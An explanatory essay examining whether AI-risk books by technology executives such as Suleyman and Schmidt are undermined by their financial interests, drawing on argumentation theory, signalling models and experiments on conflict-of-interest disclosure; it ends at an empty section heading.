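# Self-interest charges against AI risk books written by technology executives

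## The books, their authors and the charges

Since 2021, several people who have run, funded or sold artificial intelligence have written books warning the public about it. Three of the best known are *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher; *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar; and *Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Suleyman co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

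Critics say the executives who wrote these books stand to gain, through their companies, investments and defence interests, if readers believe their warnings. Defenders reply that insiders know the most about the technology and have good reason to speak.

### Three books

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) argue in *The Age of AI* that AI is changing knowledge, politics and society while people neither understand its decisions nor know how to control them. They are particularly worried about war. According to Kirkus Reviews (2021), they warn that military systems may become so responsive that an adversary is tempted to strike before the systems enter service, and they want international accords on the use of AI. Of the three books, theirs expresses the least alarm. Marc Rotenberg, in his review "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope" for *Issues in Science and Technology*,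 complained that the book lacked the dread of Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI for *The Atlantic*.

*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, came out in September 2023. Suleyman fears that AI and synthetic biology will become so cheap and widespread that a small group with a laptop or a local laboratory could do damage that once took an army. States might then fail to stop a catastrophe, or stop it only by watching everybody. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the task of keeping control over powerful technologies "the containment problem". Inventors can do little to help once a technology has spread. In a passage reprinted in Rowe's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman compares the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and who decades later had no power to prevent a nuclear war, with Henry Ford, who had no power to prevent car crashes.

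*Genesis* followed on 19 November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. In it, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect AI to help with climate change and poverty, but also to usurp human judgement. They write that people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, 2024). They also fear that states will use AI to attack each other's digital infrastructure.

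### The authors' careers

Suleyman was running an AI start-up when his book appeared, and joined Microsoft afterwards.

- 2014: Google bought DeepMind, according to 112.ua's *One of the most important books*.
- Early 2022: he founded Inflection AI, maker of a chatbot called Pi, with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman.
- September 2023, *The Coming Wave*: chief executive of Inflection AI.
- By summer 2024: chief executive of Microsoft AI.
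- March 2026: Microsoft narrowed his job to new models and "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). He still held the chief executive's title in November, when Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported on him.

Schmidt had left Google's management before either of his books on AI appeared.

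- 2001: he joined Google, where he was chief executive and chairman, and later executive chairman and technical adviser.
- Until 2021: chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the Pentagon.
- October 2021: he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation concerned with American competitiveness in AI.
- November 2021, *The Age of AI*: head of that project and owner of about 1% of Google's stock, according to Henwood (2021), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*.
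- Early 2022 and June 2023: he invested in Suleyman's Inflection AI.
- November 2024, *Genesis*: founder of the Special Competitive Studies Project and co-founder, with his wife Wendy, of the science funder Schmidt Sciences.

Their co-authors came from government, universities, publishing and Microsoft.

- Kissinger: national security adviser 1969–75 and secretary of state 1973–77; chairman of the consulting firm Kissinger Associates when *The Age of AI* appeared; died November 2023.
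- Huttenlocher: in 2021, first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing and board chair of the MacArthur Foundation.
- Mundie: at Microsoft 1992–2014, finally as chief research and strategy officer. In 2024, as Little, Brown's *GENESIS* (2024) discloses, he was advising Microsoft on quantum computing and cybersecurity and investing in young AI companies.
- Bhaskar: a British writer and publisher, author of *The Content Machine*.

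### Five charges

Critics often combine five accusations that need to be judged separately, because an author may be guilty of only one and each requires different evidence to settle.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest, such as money, could sway a duty to judge well. This creates a risk of bias but does not prove wrongdoing. The evidence comes mostly from funding announcements, share filings, dates and what the author told readers. Blackwell's, the bookseller, prints Schmidt's opinion that "nobody is better placed" than Suleyman to explain the risks and rewards of AI, and identifies Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google and the author of *The Age of AI*. Schmidt was also an investor in Suleyman's company. Inflection AI (2023) named him, along with Bill Gates, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, when it announced a $1.3 billion round that June, and Shin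 and Kahn (2023) reported it in *Fortune*, in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*. The conflict is plain, and the disclosure was public but in the wrong place, because a customer reading the endorsement would not learn of the investment. Gates also praised the book, and Suleyman later praised *Genesis*.

Another accusation is that technology executives who write about AI risk want rules that would shut out their rivals. An incumbent (a firm already established in a market, here a large AI developer or cloud company) may welcome a costly requirement that smaller firms cannot meet. Economists call a lasting barrier of this kind a moat, and they call it regulatory capture when rules are bent to serve the industry they regulate. Suleyman wants government licences for "the most sophisticated AI systems", according to the Publishers Weekly review of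 *The Coming Wave* (2023). Judging an author's motive requires knowing who would pay for the licence, who would escape it, and above all whether the author's company asks legislators for the same rule. If the company's lobbyists fight a licence that its chief executive recommends in print, the accusation is harder to sustain.

The hype charge is that warnings of AI's danger advertise its power. Henwood, writing in *The Nation*, repeated a software engineer's description of Schmidt as "a hype man for a super charged ad firm". An experiment on whether such warnings make readers more willing to buy, invest or defer would help to test the charge, as would a record of companies using the warnings to sell. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that *The Coming Wave* would change the minds of perhaps 2% of its readers, since many would open it expecting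 hype and not look closely. According to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*, Schmidt complains that the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits". This suggests that he does not believe danger sells, though it is evidence only of his opinion.

Critics also accuse authors of acting against their own books. Checking this charge requires comparing dated acts with exact passages, and the choice of passage matters. One of the ten recommendations in Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* is to slow AI development, and the next is that "credible critics must become practitioners". Suleyman now builds new models for Microsoft, which does not by itself contradict the book, though building them without the safeguards he asked for would.

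The last charge is that the speaker's past record disqualifies him. Henwood cites Kissinger's part in the secret bombing of Cambodia and the coup in Chile, and concludes that Kissinger and Schmidt should not be leading the conversation. The evidence for such a charge is an investigation, a document from the time or a witness, together with the accused person's reply. The record also has to be relevant to the subject. The bombing of Cambodia may reveal a lot about Kissinger's judgement in war, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone can control an AI system. How an executive dealt with safety or with staff at his own laboratory is much more relevant.

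### The case for insiders

The publishers sell *The Coming Wave* as the work of "the ultimate AI insider". The argument behind this sales line depends on three kinds of access.

Technology executives have access to systems that the public has not seen. In the summer of 2023, Suleyman's company was assembling 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into what it called the largest AI cluster in the world. Someone in his position sees models before their release and knows roughly what the next ones will need. Founders also have access to company decisions, so they can describe what was said when safety conflicted with a deadline, whereas outsiders can describe commercial pressure only in general. Executives have access to governments too. Schmidt's commission brought them together with military and intelligence officials, and Mundie served on advisory bodies under three presidents. Slashdot's *Bill Gates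 Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* quotes Gates, who names Suleyman's firsthand experience among the merits of his book and says that he recommends it to heads of state.

In *AI's Wave*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs liken Suleyman to the nuclear scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 out of fear of the weapons they had made. A man who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his own interest, and listeners usually trust such statements more. The hype charge disputes whether the warning harms his interest at all.

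The argument that these authors have inside knowledge fits Suleyman better than Kissinger or Mundie. Kissinger, by Henwood's account, came to the subject after hearing a conference talk about a computer that played the board game Go, and Mundie had retired from Microsoft ten years before *Genesis*. Inside knowledge also does not always show in the books. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found "precious little in the way of evidence" in *Genesis*, and *Library Journal*'s reviewer found no persuasive support for the book's picture of AI as an unstoppable force.

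Knowing the technology also doesn't mean knowing how it will affect society or what governments can do about it. Mitcham and Fuchs credit Suleyman with a sincere effort but call many of his proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". In June 2026, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that Suleyman had reversed an earlier forecast about white-collar work. He now said that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months. He made both forecasts with the same insider's authority.

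### An early statement of the charge

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman criticized *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect in 2021, within weeks of the book's publication. Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research body in New York that studies the social effects of AI. Suchman is an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University.

The critics first argue that the advances of the previous decade came less from new ideas than from data and computing power that a few large companies had gathered. They say Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher leave this out and present AI as superhuman and inevitable. In the critics' view, calling AI inevitable was useful because the public was discovering that it had a choice, as campaigners were winning bans on facial recognition and American regulators were showing an interest in breaking up concentrated power. They think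 this explains why the three write that halting AI would "merely cede the future" to braver people, or that declining to use it may come to look "perverse or even negligent".

Whittaker and Suchman then tie the book to Schmidt's work in Washington. His commission's March 2021 report recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI, giving China as the reason. The reviewers treat the book as a companion to that report and find the same three moves in both. Both describe the big companies' computing power as critical national infrastructure. They propose solutions that enrich those companies and also fund university research, which discourages academics from dissenting. They also make the companies sound too important to the nation to regulate or break up.

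The reviewers add that the book offers "product placement" for Google, since most of its examples come from Google or firms it bought: the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, the protein program AlphaFold, the language model BERT, Google Translate, Search and Assistant. The book mentions Facebook and Microsoft mainly for their failures, and it hardly mentions race, labour or the climate impact of large systems. The reviewers call the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt launched a month before publication, a "self-funded, shadow lobbying organization". Schmidt's publisher describes it as a non-profit initiative to strengthen American competitiveness, and the review includes no reply from him.

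Much of this criticism holds up. Rotenberg, who had no part in the review, made the same complaint about inevitability and found the authors too relaxed about bias. The links between Schmidt's commission, his new organisation and his book are on the public record.

The claim about regulation is weaker. Whittaker and Suchman summarise the authors' message as "Regulation is dangerous". Yet Rotenberg, who is not sympathetic to the book, reports that the authors propose licensing to validate an AI system's proficiency, deny that AI speech deserves protection as part of democratic debate, and accept that some restrictions may be necessary. The summary fits Schmidt's own remarks better than it fits the book. He had criticised the European Union's draft AI law, and when Rotenberg asked him at a public event that December how AI might strengthen democracy, he talked instead about Europe's taste for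 regulation, according to Henwood.

The product-placement claim is also weaker than the reviewers' list of examples makes it seem. Henwood says that the authors make "a great deal" of GPT-3, a language model from Google's competitor OpenAI, but the reviewers don't list it. The publisher's original description of *The Age of AI* leads with a chess program, a new antibiotic and AI-powered jets that beat human pilots in simulated dogfights, and the reviewers list only the chess program. Google may still supply most of the book's examples, but that wouldn't establish self-interest, because a former head of Google would be as likely to choose Google's work out of familiarity.

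The whole review has the same problem. Whittaker and Suchman show that the book's arguments fit the interests of Schmidt and his industry, but they offer no document or witness to show that those interests produced the arguments. They also rely on a technical judgement that the AI in the book "bears no resemblance" to anything companies were developing. That judgement was about the systems of 2021 and has not held up well.

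Whittaker and Suchman see self-interest when an executive resists regulation, whereas critics of licensing who hold the moat theory see it when he asks for regulation. Either reading may be right about a particular author and a particular rule, but a critic who accepts both leaves the executive no position on regulation that would count in his favour.

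## What a speaker's interest can prove

If critics can find a selfish motive behind any position an executive takes on regulation, finding one proves little about the position. The motive may still matter to a reader deciding whether to believe him. A warning raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether its author believes it, and how much his word should change a reader's mind.

*The Coming Wave* claims that a small group with a local laboratory could do damage that once took an army. Whether this is true depends on biology and on how cheap and easy to use the equipment becomes, not on Suleyman's stake in an AI company. The stake does give him a reason to say things he doesn't believe, but people with money in an industry usually believe in it too, so the stake alone is poor evidence that he is lying. It matters most when readers cannot check the claim and have to rely on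 his word. They then have to ask how likely he would be to make the claim if it were false, and his financial interest can affect that likelihood.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of its source. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would not elect her otherwise. Her position may be right despite her poor motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a case closer to the AI books, in which industrialists produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. These studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

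Klement thinks a belief's origin can be a good reason to think it true, if the belief comes from a reliable process such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight. But an unreliable origin only removes a reason to accept the belief, without giving a reason to deny it. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, yet the toy still gives the right answer half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, a critic would need a process that Klement calls "anti-reliable", one that is wrong much more often than right, and he thinks these are rare. Proof that money alone produced Suleyman's warning would therefore return readers to the view of AI risk they held before opening the book, without showing that AI is safe.

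That would still be worth proving, because the case for insiders is itself an argument from origins. Their defenders say that these people have seen the systems and heard the engineers, and that the best explanation for their alarm is that the danger is real. Klement accepts arguments of this form, but he also accepts replies that offer a better explanation of the belief. If an executive would have sounded the alarm anyway, to attract investors or win a contract, then his alarm is no longer good evidence. A critic who concludes only this commits no fallacy.

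### When an appeal to bias is fair

The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career studying when a personal attack is a reasonable argument. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) discusses a conversation about acid rain. Wilma argues that reports exaggerate the problem and that acting on it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she had not mentioned.

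Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good contribution. He has given the others a reason to doubt that Wilma is weighing the evidence seriously, and she now has the burden of answering him. But it must be possible for her to do so, for instance by showing that an independent agency reached the same conclusion. Bob would be wrong to treat her board seat as settling the matter. It would be worse to claim that nobody from the coal industry could ever judge it, since nothing Wilma said would then count. Krabbe and Walton call this extreme version "poisoning the well", and they regard it as always fallacious in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement by reasoning.

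Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for testing personal attacks. He wrote them for attacks on character and hypocrisy, but two work equally well for bias. One is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker deserves less credit. In Walton's example, a child whose mother smokes may fairly doubt her sincerity when she tells him not to smoke, but he would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless.

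Walton also asks whether an argument depends on the speaker's credibility at all. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* draws a related distinction between attacking an argument and doubting a statement that someone makes on his own say-so. An executive's shares are irrelevant when he sets out public evidence that readers can check, but they matter a good deal when he describes systems that only his company has seen, because readers then have little except his word. The less evidence a book contains, the stronger the appeal to bias becomes. If its reviewers were right about how little evidence *Genesis* contains, it is more open to this charge than a better documented book would be.

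Whether it is useful to point out a speaker's interests also depends on the setting. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), Walton separates a critical discussion, in which people test whether a view is right, from a negotiation, in which each side tries to get the best deal. Negotiators already know that the other side has interests, so pointing them out adds nothing. Readers of a book that advises the public may not know that the writer has interests, so it is useful to tell them.

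### A condition, not an offence

Saying that an author has a conflict of interest is a milder charge than saying he is biased. The political theorist Dennis Thompson explained the difference for doctors in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993). He defines a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of research (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

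The primary interest is the one the professional has a duty to serve. The secondary interest is usually not wrong in itself, and it could be money, a promotion, fame or the wish to help a friend. Rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of guidance for American medicine that draws on Thompson's work.

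Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one before she writes any prescriptions, and still has one if she prescribes perfectly. The National Academies give practical reasons for not considering her motives. Outsiders usually cannot discover why a professional made a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would invade many people's privacy. The doctor may not know either, because people can be influenced without being aware of it. For the same reason, an executive's sincerity doesn't settle how much weight his warning deserves. He may believe every word and still have been less careful with the evidence than he would have been without the money.

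Some professionals reply that people should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. The National Academies answer that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that the experts who could may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Readers of a book about AI catastrophes have the same problem.

However, Thompson's definition fits a doctor better than an author, because a doctor's primary duty is clear. A chief executive's main professional duty is to his company, and nobody appointed him to advise the public. But Suleyman took on something like an adviser's role when he wrote a guide to the dangers of AI for general readers, and they can reasonably hold him to that role. Schmidt is a clearer case because he chaired a national commission, which owed Congress and the Pentagon its best judgement regardless of what he owned.

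### What costless messages can convey

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from someone whose aims differ from his own. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. He sends a message, with no direct penalty if it is inaccurate, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

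In a simple model, the danger of a technology lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while an executive always wants them 0.1 higher. He cannot credibly report the exact danger. If the public took his reports at face value, he would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would start reporting 0.7.

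A cruder message does work, because it gives the executive no reason to lie. Suppose he says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds by setting precautions at the middle of the interval, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 0.3 he does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high".

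The dividing line falls at 0.5 − 2*b*, where *b* is the gap between what the executive wants and what the public wants. As the gap grows, the line moves towards zero and "high" covers more of the scale. Once the gap reaches 0.25, there is no room left for "low", so the executive would say "high" whatever he knew and the public would learn nothing from him.

Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

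In the example, the public can place the danger within less than a third of the scale after hearing "low", but only within a range covering more than two thirds of it after hearing "high". A speaker who wants more alarm therefore gives the public more information when he reassures it than when he warns it. The example also assumes that the public knows the size and direction of the gap, which readers of an executive's book seldom do.

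The executive in this model also cannot prove anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. An executive who publishes test results that outsiders can verify is closer to that speaker. His interest then gives readers less reason to doubt the results he publishes and more reason to ask which results he left out.

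### Costly signals and statements against interest

Talk is more informative when lying hurts the speaker more than telling the truth does. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) gives the sender two channels, one in which misreporting does the sender no direct harm and one in which it does. Similarly, an executive can predict almost anything in a book without penalty, but if he lies under oath about what his own laboratory's tests found, he could be prosecuted. His testimony therefore deserves more trust than his book, even though he holds the same shares in both cases.

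An action, like sworn testimony, can be evidence that a speaker means what he says. Economists call an action a costly signal when the loss it involves would deter someone insincere, as when a safety researcher resigns and gives up valuable shares. A statement against interest, which harms the speaker in some way, is credible for the same reason.

Speaking against one's own interest is mainly evidence of sincerity. Klement imagines a politician who loses campaign contributions over her stand on gun control. People might applaud her courage, he says, but it would be a fallacy to infer that she must be right about guns. She would also need to be in a position to know. An executive who damages his own company by warning about AI probably means it, but the damage is no evidence that he understands biology or government, and reviewers of *The Coming Wave* doubted Suleyman's grasp of government.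 The speaker also has to lose something by speaking, which he does not if a grave warning brings in more investors than it drives away.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is real, and an executive would warn of it with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 300, and the executive warns in 180 of those. He also warns in 280 of the 700 cases where it is not real. Of his 460 warnings, 180 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise his estimate from 30% to about 39%.

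Now suppose the warning comes from a disinterested expert, who would give it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and only 0.1 if it is not. She gives 180 correct warnings and 70 false ones, so the listener should move to 72%. The executive is just as likely to warn of a real danger, so the two differ only in how often they raise false alarms.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as one number, the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. The table also includes an executive who expects to lose money by warning and therefore rarely warns.

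| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains by warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |
| Executive who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% |

Even an executive who gains by warning of danger raises the listener's estimate of it. If a critic shows that the executive gives more false alarms than people thought, the executive's likelihood ratio moves closer to 1, and at 1 his warning is worthless as evidence. To push the listener's estimate below the initial 30%, the critic would have to show that the executive warns more often when there is no danger than when there is, which would make him an example of Klement's rare anti-reliable source.

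Warnings from several executives are weaker evidence when the executives are not independent. If two executives like the one in the top row reached their views independently, their warnings together would raise the listener's estimate to 49%. If both would warn or stay silent for the same reason, such as shares in the same company, the estimate should stay at 39%. Schmidt invested in Suleyman's company and praised his book, so readers should not count the two men as fully independent witnesses.

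Experiments are needed to find out how real audiences treat speakers who have a stake in the matter. The arithmetic shows only how audiences ought to reason if they knew the probabilities, and nobody knows them for an actual executive.

### Which way the interest pulls

The top row of the table applies only if the executive gains by warning, which critics often assume without defending. A warning can persuade investors that his product is powerful, but it can also persuade a government to restrict it. If his fear of restriction is stronger than his hope of attracting investors, he belongs in the bottom row, and his warning deserves more weight than a disinterested expert's. The same warning could therefore justify an estimate of 39% or 87%, depending on his interests. A critic has to show that the executive gains on balance before discounting what he says.

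Krabbe and Walton describe a similar trap for Wilma. If she says acid rain is a minor problem, Bob can accuse her of bias. If she says it is a serious problem, he can accuse her of hypocrisy for working with a coal company. The accusations rest on opposite observations, that her views fit her interests too well or that they don't fit her conduct. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out in 1991. Their solution lets Bob make either accusation but leaves Wilma room to answer it.

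Pointing out that an executive's interests are mixed only partly restores his credibility. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to belong in the top row or the bottom one. The chance of a warning is then 0.45 if the danger is real and 0.21 if it is not, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to about 48%. That is higher than it would be after a warning from a speaker who certainly gains by alarm, but far lower than after one from the expert. Not knowing the direction of the bias justifies some caution, though less than the critics want.

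The direction of an executive's interest can also change from one claim to the next within a single book. An executive who writes that AI will soon be enormously powerful is helping to sell it. If he asks governments to license the most capable systems, he may help or hurt his company. If governments enforced Suleyman's recommendation to slow AI development, it would cost any company that makes its money from new models. Discounting every claim in *The Coming Wave* by the same amount would therefore discount some too much and others too little.

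## How audiences judge experts with a stake

Psychologists, and later economists, have tested how real listeners treat speakers with a stake, mostly with students and on subjects far from AI.

### Speakers who surprise their audience

In an experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. The chapter explains that people trust a speaker more when he has nothing to gain.

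Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists this experiment among nine in which speakers took a position that their background or situation made unlikely. Audiences generally rated these speakers as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial than speakers who took the expected position, and were more likely to be persuaded by the unexpected position. The higher ratings for expertise look like the fallacy Klement warned of, mistaking sincerity for knowledge.

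The effect did not always appear. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what his audience expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they had no expectations about. People can apparently trust a speaker less and still be persuaded by him. Wood suspects that some experimenters failed to create the expectation they wanted, since few of them measured it.

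A reader who expects AI executives to praise their products will be surprised when Suleyman calls his dangerous, and these studies suggest that she will believe him more readily. If she has already heard the charge that such warnings are hype, she will expect a warning from him and give him less credit for it. Critics can therefore use this charge to make *The Coming Wave* less persuasive without disputing anything in it.

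### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken ran an experiment, published in 1978, on why listeners distrust a speaker. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The experimenters described the problem so that participants began with no strong opinion. The participants then received a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor.

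Some participants learned that a lawyer had been affiliated with environmental interests, and others that he had been affiliated with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had an environmentalist background, participants thought he was sincere but suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which she calls a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive.

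An executive who has spent years among people who build AI may be suspected of a knowledge bias, and of a reporting bias too if his investors are listening. His defenders can answer the suspicion of reporting bias by showing that he is sincere, as Mitcham and Fuchs believe Suleyman to be. But the environmentalist lawyer's sincerity did not remove the suspicion of a knowledge bias.

According to Wood, listeners first ask why a speaker took his position, then decide whether he is biased, and only then change their minds or refuse to. She assumed that they rely on this shortcut mainly when a subject does not affect them much, because checking the arguments takes more effort. She also predicted that people who strongly disagreed with a message would blame bias even if the speaker had no apparent reason to be biased. If she was right, a reader who finds AI catastrophe absurd will not take it more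 seriously after learning that the author loses money by predicting it.

### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosing a hidden interest, such as Schmidt's investment in the company of an author he was praising, is the obvious remedy, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can make matters worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in full.

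The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and made each either an adviser or an estimator. Estimators had to guess the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, which an estimator read before seeing the jar.

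Estimators always earned more for accuracy, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. Some advisers were paid the same way. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these advisers, the estimator also saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

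The jars held $18.16 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $20.16 when the estimator did not know about the adviser's incentive, and $24.16 when the form disclosed it. Advisers also gave private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated. They exaggerated by an average of $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it.

Estimators who read the disclosure relied less on the advice. Their guesses differed from it by $7.64 on average, compared with $5.17 for estimators who did not know about the conflict, although this difference was not statistically significant. The extra discounting of about $2.50 did not offset the roughly $4 of extra inflation in the advice, so the average error was higher with disclosure ($6.69) than without it ($5.14).

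Cain acknowledges a flaw in this experiment. Most people underestimated the jars' contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further off. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000, and advisers' private estimates were reasonably accurate. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

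| Adviser's incentive | Jars: advice | Jars: estimate | Jars: estimator's pay per round | Houses: advice | Houses: estimate | Houses: estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| High guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

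When advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, estimators discounted their advice on houses by about $14,000 more, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,000. Estimators' pay fell by more than a third, a significant drop, while the corresponding drop for the jars fell just short of significance. The evidence for how disclosure hurt estimators is weaker. Cain attributes the loss to guesses that were both higher and more scattered, but neither change was significant on its own.

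### Why listeners discounted too little

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had received a warning, an effect that Cain calls moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in later experiments and reported that either can lead advisers to give more biased advice after a disclosure.

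The estimators struggled partly because, unlike the public in Crawford and Sobel's model, they didn't know how much to subtract. Cain adds that most people think of biased advice as deliberate dishonesty. They overlook the bias of honest advisers and so tend to discount advice too little.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, with prizes for accurate answers. Before answering, the students saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to guess too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant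 difference.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even increase trust. Cain gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug's maker funds her research. The patient may conclude that the doctor is unusually open or knows a lot about the drug. The publishers of *The Coming Wave* rely on a similar inference when they present Suleyman's industry career, the source of his conflict of interest, as a reason to trust him.

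### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that it did so when estimators received feedback and advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang (2009) found the same when investors could punish bad advisers. Sah (2019) argued that disclosure also reduces bias in medicine because it reminds doctors to put patients first.

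Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a narrow range that contained the true value. Many advisers went outside it, and the feedback exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Some of Sah's medical advisers knew the option they recommended was clearly worse for the patient. Cain and Banker argue that real advisers seldom have such clear information and can usually believe, or at least claim to believe, what they recommend.

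Cain is defending his own earlier work, so he has an interest too, but readers can check his argument against the designs of the experiments. His argument also applies well to books about AI. Suleyman's warning about a small group with a local laboratory may take many years to prove right or wrong. Even if nothing happens, he can say that he believed the warning, or that governments took precautions in time. Readers cannot fine him, and few will get the kind of feedback the estimators received.

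But executives also have reputations to protect, and they compete with other experts for attention. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. A reader who compares several books on AI is better able to judge their claims than one who reads only Suleyman's, as long as the other authors do not share his interests.

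### Evidence from sponsored medical research

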